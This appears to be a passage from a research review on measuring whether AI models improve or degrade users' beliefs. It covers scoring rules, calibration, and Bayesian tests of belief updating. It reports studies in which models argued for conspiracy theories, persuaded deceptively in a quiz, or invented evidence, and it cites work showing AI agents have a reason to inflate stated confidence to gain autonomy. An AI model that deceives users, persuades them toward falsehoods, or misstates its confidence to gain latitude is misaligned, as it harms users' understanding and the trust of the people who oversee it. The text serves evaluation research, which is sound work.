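A proper scoring rule ensures honest reports only if the person has no other stake in the answer. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study AI agents that gain more freedom to act by reporting high confidence, and prove that this gives them a reason to inflate it. The same arithmetic applies to a participant who wants to please the researcher. If the participant gains $a \cdot r$ from reporting $r$, on top of her Brier score, her best report is $p + a/2$, where $p$ is what she believes. With $a = 0.1$, she reports 5 percentage points more than she believes. Lovén and colleagues also cite work showing that giving a prize only to the best forecaster pushes people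 toward extreme answers.

Measuring one person's calibration takes many answers, often 100 or more according to the research that Hegeman and colleagues cite. Studies of ordinary conversations rarely collect that many from each person, so evaluators usually have to pool answers from different people. Pooling can make a group look calibrated when half its members are overconfident and half are underconfident.

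### Claims that resolve late

Nobody yet knows whether a new congestion charge will reduce traffic over five years. An evaluator can record users' probability estimates now and score them once the outcome is known, without contacting the users again. By then, however, the developer may have replaced the assistant.

Asking only about events due within weeks or months gives faster results, but the results may not hold for longer-range questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this criticism of ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with elite human forecasters. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and most of those were short-range. The criticism is valid, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison.

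Scoring only the predictions that have resolved so far introduces another bias. "The government will fall before 2030" could turn out true next month, but it can't turn out false until the deadline. Early results therefore contain too many true claims, and an assistant that makes people expect dramatic events will look better than it should. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early.

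### Political knowledge after chatbots and after web search

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested what people learn when they look things up for themselves. In the first trial, 1,147 UK residents rated 16 statements, eight true and eight false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each participant researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed without research.

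Luettgau and colleagues measured knowledge as the gap between participants' agreement with true statements and their agreement with false ones. This measure is closer to resolution than to calibration. An assistant that made people agree more with every statement, like the one in the tax example, would leave the gap unchanged. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from disagree to agree rather than giving credences, so the results do not show whether anyone became overconfident.

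Research widened the gap by an average of 0.26 log-odds units in the statistical model. The difference between chatbot and search users was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two worked equally well, but they had decided in advance that only differences between −0.05 and 0.05 were negligible, and the interval extends beyond that range on both sides. The trial detected no difference, but it could not rule out one about half as large as the average gain.

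In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter users or to persuade them, and users' knowledge rose about as much as it did with the standard version. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. Larger gains when it argued for the truth could have offset losses when it argued against it, much as gains and losses nearly cancelled in the quiz by Liu and colleagues.

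Doing research also moved people toward progressive political views, by similar amounts whether they used chatbots or search. Accuracy scoring cannot evaluate that change, because there is no set of correct answers to compare those views against.

The sessions were short, and the chatbots are now old and mostly could not search the web. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by AISI, the UK government institute that ran the study, warns that the pattern may change with new models. A US study, Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning*, gives the main finding some support. Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to research crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, and about as much as Google users.

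### More accurate and more overconfident

An assistant can improve people's answers while making them too sure of those answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions, consulted a language model and answered again. The average probability they assigned to the correct answer rose from 52% to 75%. The probability they assigned to the model's guess rose further, from 53% to 81%, although the model was right only 75% of the time. Participants' final answers were 71% accurate, so they would have done better by copying the model every time.

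Sun and colleagues measured how seeing a model's answer changes people's accuracy and overconfidence. They asked people reasoning questions, showed some of them an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and let them revise their own. Seeing the model's answer, with or without its stated confidence, raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 7 percentage points. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's stated confidence.

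The Brier score can improve while users become more overconfident. As a rough illustration, suppose everyone in a group is equally confident. With 66% accuracy and 70% confidence, the average score is 0.226. If accuracy rises to 72% and confidence to 83.6%, the score improves to 0.215, even though overconfidence has grown from 4 to 11.6 points and the squared calibration error has grown about eightfold.

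Whether the gain in accuracy makes up for the overconfidence depends on how people use their answers. Sun and colleagues show in a model that overconfidence does no harm when only the answer matters, as in a quiz. When people also decide how much money or effort to stake on being right, overconfidence leads them to stake too much, and the resulting loss can outweigh the benefit of greater accuracy.

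People can become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a November 2026 MIT press release on WebWire, describes research on people who don't realise that an AI is telling them something they already know, which can make their decisions worse. For example, a user might be 70% sure of a claim because of a newspaper article, then become 80% sure when an assistant summarises the same article. If 70% was well calibrated, her average penalty on claims like this rises by 0.01.

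### A worse-calibrated AI that improved human calibration

Hegeman and colleagues found in their blood-cell experiment that people did not learn good calibration from a well-calibrated AI. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged cells without feedback or AI.

Everyone saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was about 94% accurate, but in different forms. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given its accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were closer to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

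| What participants saw | AI's calibration error | Participants' calibration error before | Change by the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | Fell to 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | Essentially none |
| Category only | No probabilities shown | 0.067 | Essentially none |

The likely explanation is that novices began far too certain. The cautious display showed a level of doubt that suited their ability, while the recalibrated display was even more extreme than their own early answers. Participants who saw the cautious display seem to have copied its general level of caution without learning which cells were difficult. Classification accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups, and the cautious-display group had no clear advantage in resolution.

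Evaluators should score the users as well as the AI. In an audit of the AI's probabilities alone, the recalibrated display would have come out ahead, even though it did not improve participants' calibration. But the better score for the cautious display does not settle whether a developer should use it, because that display understates how reliable the AI is. Hegeman and colleagues say their result does not justify covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty, and that developers should disclose any adjustment made for teaching. The experiment covered one visual task in a single session, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

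### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Forecasting questions avoid some problems of quizzes because the AI can't have memorised the answers. In the best-known experiment, now mainly of historical interest, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model (Schoenegger and Park, 2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*). One assistant gave advice modelled on the methods of top forecasters, and another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. Both improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a control group that had a weaker model.

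Even the deliberately bad assistant improved accuracy, so better scores do not prove that the advice was sound. The result also depended heavily on one question. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. With only six questions, one surprising outcome can dominate an average of squared errors. The published version of *AI-augmented predictions* calls for more research because of such outliers.

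AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that top human forecasters already use AI in their research. Studies now need to compare AI-assisted people with both unassisted people and the AI alone.

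*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) made both comparisons in a small pilot. Participants worked in teams but gave individual forecasts on live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Ming multiplies Brier scores by 100, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 25.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
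| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

Weighted by group size, the three groups with AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than people without it. But one of those groups did worse than someone answering 50% to everything, and another came close to the market, so an evaluator should publish the spread of scores along with the mean. The pilot does not show that a style of use caused good or bad forecasts, because Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, and two of the groups had only nine members.

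Scoring users individually also doesn't reveal errors they share. If a thousand people make unrelated mistakes about next year's inflation, many of the mistakes cancel out in the average forecast. If they all consult one AI system and adopt its mistake, the average forecast is wrong too, although each person's Brier score may be no worse than before. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy and neglected this correlation between errors. To detect it, an evaluator has to score the group's average forecast as well as each member's.

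## Counting only influence that makes beliefs less accurate

An evaluator with an answer key can also score each belief change separately. Under this proposal, only changes that move a belief away from the truth count as harmful influence. The assistant that cited a forged court record therefore did harm, while the assistant that described the grapefruit trials did none, however far it moved its user's beliefs.

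Sorting changes in belief by whether they make beliefs more or less accurate stops gains and losses from cancelling out in an average. But the result then depends on an answer key that someone has to write.

### Switches between right and wrong answers

The simplest version counts switches. It suits research on how doctors use AI advice, because a diagnosis is usually either right or wrong. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, classify each decision by whether the doctor was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the doctor's final decision was right. That gives eight combinations. In four of them, the doctor and the AI start out disagreeing:

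| Doctor's first judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the doctor |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The doctor rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the doctor |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The doctor resisted bad advice |

Of these four cases, only the one in which the AI misled the doctor counts as harmful influence. Harmful influence also includes cases in which a doctor abandons a right answer after the AI has agreed with it.

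The first judgment matters because many common measures record only how often people's final decisions match the AI's. A match may mean only that the person already agreed. Across four studies of clinicians, Campagner and colleagues found that final decisions matched the AI's advice 79% of the time, but clinicians changed their answers in only 8% of cases.

Two of the studies show why an evaluator needs to count helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Orthopaedists looking for fractures on X-rays changed 24 of every 100 answers after seeing the AI's advice, about 17 for the better and 7 for the worse. Medical staff reading heart traces changed 10 of every 100, only one or two of them for the worse. The heart-trace assistant looks far better if we count only harmful changes, but the X-ray assistant looks slightly better if we subtract harmful changes from helpful ones, at about 9 per 100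 compared with 7. The X-ray figures are uncertain because seven orthopaedists judged only twelve images each, so there were only about six harmful changes in all.

Counting switches misses changes in confidence. Campagner and colleagues partly capture these by asking doctors how confident they are. They count it as a good result when a doctor who was already right becomes more confident after the AI agrees, or when a doctor who was wrong becomes less confident after the AI makes the same mistake.

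### Adding up the size of the changes

With credences, an evaluator can use the Brier score to measure how much harm each change did. If a user moves from $b_0$ to $b_1$ on a claim whose truth value is $y$, the harm $h$ and the gain $g$ are

$$h = \max\{0,\ (b_1-y)^2-(b_0-y)^2\}, \qquad g = \max\{0,\ (b_0-y)^2-(b_1-y)^2\}$$

For any single change in a user's belief, gain and harm can't both be above zero. Averaged over many users and claims, gain minus harm equals the improvement in the mean Brier score.

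The size of the changes matters because direction alone can be misleading. Suppose users start at 50% on a set of claims, 70% of which are true, and an assistant raises their belief in every claim to 99% by telling them that each is practically certain. Seventy percent of the changes are toward the truth, and the average distance between belief and truth falls from 50 points to about 30. Yet the mean Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.294 because users are now almost certain of the false claims.

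| Where users end up | Moves toward the truth | Average gain | Average harm | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the assistant says nothing) | None | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.210 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.294 |

Measuring only the direction of influence gives the same result for an assistant that leaves users at 70% confidence and one that leaves them at 99%. The Brier score distinguishes the two because here users' average score improves as their confidence rises to 70%, then gets worse, and above 90% it is worse than when they started.

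The table also shows a problem with counting only harm. An assistant that says nothing gets a perfect score of zero. The assistant that leaves users at 70% gives the best answer it can without being able to tell the claims apart, but it still does measurable harm because three in ten claims are false. That harm is bad luck, and an honest assistant in the same position could avoid it only by telling users less.

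Evaluators can deal with this by reporting gain next to harm, and by comparing the harm with what a well-calibrated answer would have caused. In this example, the overconfident assistant caused 0.147 more harm than the calibrated one. The comparison only makes sense over many claims, because even a good answer can leave a single user further from the truth.

### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

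The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, which had 3,996 participants in all, come close to a direct test of this measure. Only people who rated their theory between 25% and 75% likely could take part, so beliefs had room to move both ways. Three of the four experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
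|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first experiment, participants began at 55% on average. As a rough illustration, suppose everyone was at this average and every theory was false. The chatbot that promoted theories would then have raised the Brier penalty from 0.30 to 0.47, while the one that argued against them would have lowered it to 0.18.

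OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to reduce the harm. The standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, the same rate as the model without safeguards.

Telling the model that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments made much more difference. The third experiment added this instruction and withdrew the permission to invent evidence. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points, less than half the effect in the second experiment, but it was still about as good at arguing people out of their theories. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory as asked, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of the effect it had when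 free to lie.

Much of the harm remained even after an instruction removed most of the false claims. The chatbot could still use selective truth, emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theories still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. An evaluator who checked each sentence and found few falsehoods might have passed these conversations. Scoring users' beliefs detects the harm because it measures whether they became less accurate, even if the chatbot's claims were true.

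This measure records no harm when a chatbot lies to talk someone out of a false theory, just as it records none when a chatbot invents a source for a true claim. Anyone who objects to such lies has to count them separately. In these experiments, lying added very little to the chatbot's persuasive effect. The model reduced belief by 11.0 points when told to be accurate, which was not significantly different from the 12 or 13 points when it was free to invent evidence.

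These comparisons are limited because the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment and did not preregister the third. They also did not include a group that had no persuasive conversation, and relied instead on earlier studies in which people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

Users' ratings would not have revealed the harm. Participants in the first experiment rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information (6.15 on a 10-point scale, compared with 5.14), and had a larger increase in trust in AI after talking to it. But the paper is inconsistent about the ratings. Its abstract and discussion say that the promoting chatbots were rated higher, while one analysis that pools all four experiments reports higher ratings for the chatbots that argued against the theories.

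In the first experiment, the corrections lowered misled participants' belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also gave the corrective conversation to people whom a chatbot had argued out of a theory. Those people kept their lower belief, so the correction did more than reverse whatever the last chatbot had said. But it came within minutes and with an admission that the first chatbot may have used fabricated information. People misled by an assistant in daily life rarely get a correction that quickly or an admission like that.

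Compared with the start, participants in the first experiment were less accurate before the correction and more accurate after it. An evaluator has to decide which of these two moments to score.

### The fourth experiment: newer models and social media posts

The fourth experiment compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time. All had their normal safeguards, and the researchers again gave them permission to invent evidence. These are the results when they told the models to argue for the theory:

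| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini each did more harm than GPT-4o. The model with the highest share of false claims was not the most harmful of them. Claude's share of false claims was half of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief by seven points more. With so few models this could easily be chance, but it is another reason not to use the accuracy of an assistant's claims as a measure of the accuracy of its users' beliefs.

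Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot had argued against their theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The chatbots that promoted theories had much less effect. Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no detectable change. These chatbots seem to have made people more inclined to believe the theory but not much more willing to say so in public. A harm score based on private beliefs will therefore be too high for an evaluator who cares mainly about what users pass on to others.

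### Honest and deceptive persuasion in a quiz

In Liu and colleagues' ten-question quiz, some quiz takers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their partner and others had a person whom the researchers paid for success. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
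|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy more than paid humans did when it was honest, and when both were deceptive, it lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points more than they did. In a second experiment with different topics, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it was honest and lowered it by 17.5 when it was deceptive.

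AI can seem better at misleading people than informing them because people who start at 70% accuracy can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70. Relative to those limits, Claude's honest persuasion had the larger effect, producing about 41% of the largest possible gain, while its deceptive persuasion produced about 22% of the largest possible loss. Liu and colleagues also note this imbalance and suggest using harder questions, which people working alone answer correctly about half the time. Evaluators who add up harm should use such questions too, because otherwise their totals will partly reflect how much users knew at the start.

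The harm also shrank over time. With each question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's advice when it was wrong, with no clear decline when it was right. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, their overall rate of following Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Nothing similar happened with human persuaders. Testing a deceptive assistant on one question would therefore overstate its effect on people who keep using it and can recognise some of its errors. Outside a quiz, though, most users haven't been warned that their assistant might argue for the wrong answer.

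### More information, less of it accurate

Opinions about policy can't be marked right or wrong, so Hackenburg and colleagues could not sort the opinion changes in their 2025 UK experiments by accuracy. Instead, they had an AI fact-checker with web access rate the models' claims. It judged 81% of the 466,769 claims more accurate than not.

As in Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments with debaters, conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

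The conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Its users therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they believed, so an evaluator would have to ask users about the claims rather than only count them.

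Telling a model to use facts is evidently different from telling it to be accurate. Telling GPT-4o to fill its arguments with evidence made its claims less reliable, while telling it to be truthful, as Costello and colleagues did, made them more reliable.

The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the open model Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. In the conspiracy experiments, however, the model was much less effective at promoting theories when it had to be truthful. The results probably differ because both sides of an ordinary policy debate can draw on plenty of true facts, while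 someone promoting a false theory soon runs out of them.

### Who writes the answer key

An AI system did much of the marking in both sets of experiments. In the 2025 UK experiments, the AI fact-checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professionals, which is good enough to compare averages over thousands of claims. This is less reassuring if the fact-checker's remaining errors are ones the assistant also makes, which could easily happen when both learned from similar text.

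Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5 claims out of 100. One assistant is right about all 100 and moves its users from 50% to 80% confidence in whatever is true. Because of the errors in the key, its users appear to move away from the truth on five claims, which gives it an average harm score of 0.02. A second assistant makes the same five mistakes as the key and moves its users just as far toward its own answers. It gets a harm score of zero, better than the first assistant's, even though it misled its users on five claims.

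Evaluators can reduce this risk by having people independent of the developer write the key before the test begins, and by using a fact-checker that is not built on the model under test. They can also score the results against two separate keys. If the assistants rank differently under the two keys, the evaluation has not established which is safer.

An assistant's score depends on the choice of claims as much as on its answers. In the conspiracy experiments, the fact-checker rated only 2% of the theories true. A chatbot that disputed every conspiracy theory would score very well on that list, even though it would also deny that Watergate happened. Evaluators have to balance true and false claims within each subject, because if most of the false claims appeal to one political party, an assistant could score better by distrusting that party.

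Many important claims have no settled answer, so evaluators tend to judge them by expert opinion. But experts are sometimes wrong, and a user who moves toward a correct minority view will then count as harmed. Evaluators can partly address this by calculating the user's expected Brier score from the probability that experts give the claim, rather than marking the claim true or false. Users then do best by matching that probability. Suppose experts put a claim at 60% and an assistant moves a user from 50% to 90%. If the answer key marks the claim as true, her Brier penalty falls by 0.24. With the 60% figure, her expected penalty rises by 0.08, because the assistant has made her far more confident than the experts are.

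This measures agreement with experts, and an evaluator should call it that in the results. It does not protect against a mistaken consensus. Users probably want an assistant to agree with experts on most medical questions, but such agreement is a much poorer substitute for the truth when the experts have a stake in the dispute or have barely looked at the evidence.

Questions of value have no answer key. Whether a congestion charge is fair depends partly on facts, such as who drives into the city and what they earn, and an evaluator can test beliefs about those. But an assistant could turn someone against the charge without changing any of their factual beliefs, perhaps by dwelling on one unlucky driver. This measure would then record no harm, but that would not be evidence of safety. An evaluator should leave questions of value out and report how many of the users' conversations were about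 them.

### Conspiracy theories about events still unfolding

Accuracy is hardest to judge when the facts are still coming out. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with Americans who suspected a conspiracy. The first had 472 participants and ran in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second had 1,042 and ran in the week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants talked to a Google Gemini model that tried to reduce their suspicion. Others read a list of 15 known facts, or debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

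In both experiments, the persuasive conversations lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points more than the chat about pets did. Compared with the list of facts, they lowered it by 5.6 points more in the first experiment and 6.5 more in the second.

After the attack on Trump, almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives, so the model relied less on facts than chatbots do when they discuss older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, recommended credible sources and asked people what would change their minds. This was reasonable advice so soon after the attack, but it was general enough that the model could have given it just as easily if there had been a plot. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies. They expect, and hope, that such persuasion would fail in those cases, at least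 if evidence of the plot was available, but such evidence is often unavailable in the first days.

Still, an evaluator can sometimes judge a change in belief before the truth is known. Participants' suspicions averaged about 65 on a 100-point scale before the conversations about Trump. If we treat that as a probability, a fall to 58% counts as an improvement under the midpoint rule from the tax example, as long as a fair estimate at the time was below about 61%. The evaluator only has to defend an estimate below that threshold, and doesn't need to know whether there was a plot.

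Accuracy is easy to judge for a theory such as the one that the shooting was staged, but much harder for another statement participants rated, that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attack. A few days after a shooting, some factors are nearly always undisclosed, and the gunman's motives were still unclear when the researchers wrote up the study two years later. The AI lowered agreement with that statement by about 7.6 points in both experiments. If the statement is read broadly enough to be true, this result counts as a harm rather than a benefit.

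The opposite kind of error occurred in 34 conversations in the second experiment, where Gemini told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training ended before his death. Only seven of those people were among the conspiracy believers the researchers analysed, and leaving them out did not materially change the immediate effects. But if such a conversation lowers someone's belief in a plot, an evaluator who asks only about the plot will record an improvement. To catch the mistake, she also has to ask about undisputed facts, such as whether Kirk is dead.

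Effects can also spread to claims outside the test. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police arrested a gunman hiding at one of his properties. Participants who had earlier talked to the persuasive AI had about half the odds of believing that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about the second incident. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting, so the evidence is mixed. If the effect is real, whether it makes beliefs more or less accurate depends on facts that did not exist at the time of the conversation. An evaluator can save the transcripts and answers and rescore them as investigations finish, but users have to decide what to believe long before then.

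## Testing belief changes when no answer key exists

While the facts about an event are still emerging, an evaluator cannot tell whether users' beliefs became more accurate, but she can check whether they changed in a way that Bayes' rule allows. The rule limits how a person's credence can move, and the limit is the same whether the claim turns out to be true or false.

Suppose a woman is 30% sure that a congestion charge would reduce traffic in her city, and is about to ask an assistant about it. If she knew she would be 60% sure after the conversation, she should be 60% sure already. She can expect her confidence to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

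To derive this, let $b_0$ be her credence now and $b_1$ her credence afterwards. For each answer $s$ that the assistant might give, $P(s)$ is how likely she thinks that answer is, and $P(\text{claim} \mid s)$ is her credence after hearing it. Her expected credence is

$$\mathbb{E}[b_1] = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{claim} \mid s) = P(\text{claim}) = b_0$$

Each term in the sum is the chance that she hears a particular answer and the claim is true, so the terms add up to the total chance that the claim is true. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if the best forecast of its next value is always its current value.

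### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test on this property. Their idea is that a person who is learning should become more certain on average, so beliefs that swing about without becoming more certain are suspicious. They measure movement as the squared change in credence, and uncertainty as $b(1-b)$, which is also the Brier score that an honest person expects. Excess movement is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty:

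$$(b_1-b_0)^2 - \big[b_0(1-b_0) - b_1(1-b_1)\big] = (2b_0-1)(b_0-b_1)$$

Expanding the left side cancels the $b_1^2$ terms and leaves the right side. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, the average of $b_1$ is $b_0$, so the average of the right side is zero. Her expected squared movement therefore equals her expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose everyone who asks about the congestion charge moves from 0.3 to 0.6. Movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty rises by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24, so excess movement is 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12. Now suppose instead that half of the users move to 0.6 and the other half to 0. Movement is still 0.09 for each user, but average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to 0.12, so excess movement is zero.

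A positive result suggests that people overreacted to what they heard or gave too little weight to what they already knew. A negative result suggests that they underreacted, or that they became surer of their existing view than the evidence justified.

### Steering that the test cannot detect

If a user starts at exactly 50%, then $2b_0 - 1$ is zero, so excess movement is zero wherever she ends up. The users who asked about grapefruit juice and the politician's bribe both went from 50% to 80%. In each case, movement was 0.09 and uncertainty fell by 0.09, so the test doesn't distinguish the forged court record from the real trials.

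Starting near 50% is almost as bad. A push from 45% to 75% produces an excess of only 0.03, a quarter of the excess from a push from 30% to 60%. Researchers often choose claims near the middle of the scale so that beliefs can move both ways, but evaluators using this test need claims that users find fairly likely or fairly unlikely at the start.

Results from above and below 50% can also cancel out. The table compares four invented assistants, each with half its users in each starting group:

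| What the assistant does | How credences change | Average change | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes every claim | 30% to 60%, 70% to 100% | +30 points | 0 |
| Confirms what users suspect | 20% to 10%, 80% to 90% | 0 | −0.06 |
| Casts doubt on what users think | 20% to 40%, 80% to 60% | 0 | +0.12 |
| Pushes everyone toward 50%, then back | 20% to 50% to 20%, 80% to 50% to 80% | 0 | +0.18 |

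The average change clearly reveals the assistant that promotes everything, which excess movement misses, but it doesn't reveal the other three. An evaluator should therefore report both measures, with separate figures for excess movement among users who started above and below 50%. In simulations from the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin found that checking the average change rarely detected common errors of reasoning, but they expect it to do better when people drift toward one particular answer. An evaluator who knows which answer would benefit the assistant's owner can check for drift toward that answer.

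Asking for a credence after every message, as Moore and colleagues did, gives the test more data. If a user goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, her excess movement is zero on the way up and 0.18 on the way down, because her beliefs moved twice and she ended no more certain than she began.

In principle, a single person's record can be enough evidence that they aren't following Bayes' rule. Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 50% and follows the rule has less than a 5% chance of accumulating total movement above about 2.07. But a user swinging between 25% and 75% would need nine swings to pass that limit, and few conversations about a congestion charge last that long, so in practice evaluators have to pool data from many people and many claims.

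### Many claims, fair starting points and noisy answers

Pooling people is not enough if they all hear about the same evidence. Suppose a careful new study finds that congestion charges work, and an assistant accurately describes it to a thousand users. All of them might rightly move from 30% to 60%. If the study had found the opposite, all of them might have moved to 0%. The excess of 0.12 in the first case reflects how one study happened to turn out, so a thousand users asking about one claim count as closer to one observation than to a thousand.

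The evaluator therefore needs many claims whose evidence is unrelated. Augenblick and Rabin account for shared evidence by treating forecasts about the same event as related in their statistics. As a rule of thumb, they also advise against using their main test unless total movement across the data is at least 3, which takes 34 changes of 30 points or 300 changes of 10 points.

The test also assumes that people's starting credences are right on average. Students who are 30% confident of a theorem and 95% confident after following its proof have an excess movement of 0.26, more than twice that of the users who all moved from 30% to 60%. If the teacher covers only true theorems that students doubt, the results will be the same for every new class, and good teaching will fail the test. To make the test fair, the evaluator would have to include false statements that students also find 30% likely,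 in the right proportion. Without an answer key, she can't be sure she has done so.

Careless answers create a similar problem. If each reported credence equals the person's real one plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess rises by $2\sigma^2$ per change. A typical error of 5 percentage points adds 0.005 per change, and one of 10 points adds 0.02. Rounding usually matters less, although in one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 10% made movement look about 9% too large.

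*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this noise and subtracts it. If an answer is too high by accident, the credence seems to jump up and then fall back at the next question, so the size of these reversals indicates the amount of noise. On a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, the excess was 0.024 before the correction and indistinguishable from zero after it.

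This method needs at least three ratings from each person, and it can remove real effects along with the noise. Some participants in the study by Moore and colleagues partly reversed their early changes. If they had overreacted and then reconsidered, the correction would treat part of their overreaction as careless answering. Asking the same question twice before the conversation would measure noise more cleanly, though people may remember their first answer.

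A randomised comparison group that reads an accurate summary of the evidence also helps. Its members should start with the same mistaken beliefs as the assistant's users and make the same careless errors, so subtracting their excess movement from the users' removes much of both problems. But someone then has to judge which summary is accurate, and avoiding that judgment was the main advantage of this test.

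### How people's updating compares with Bayes' rule

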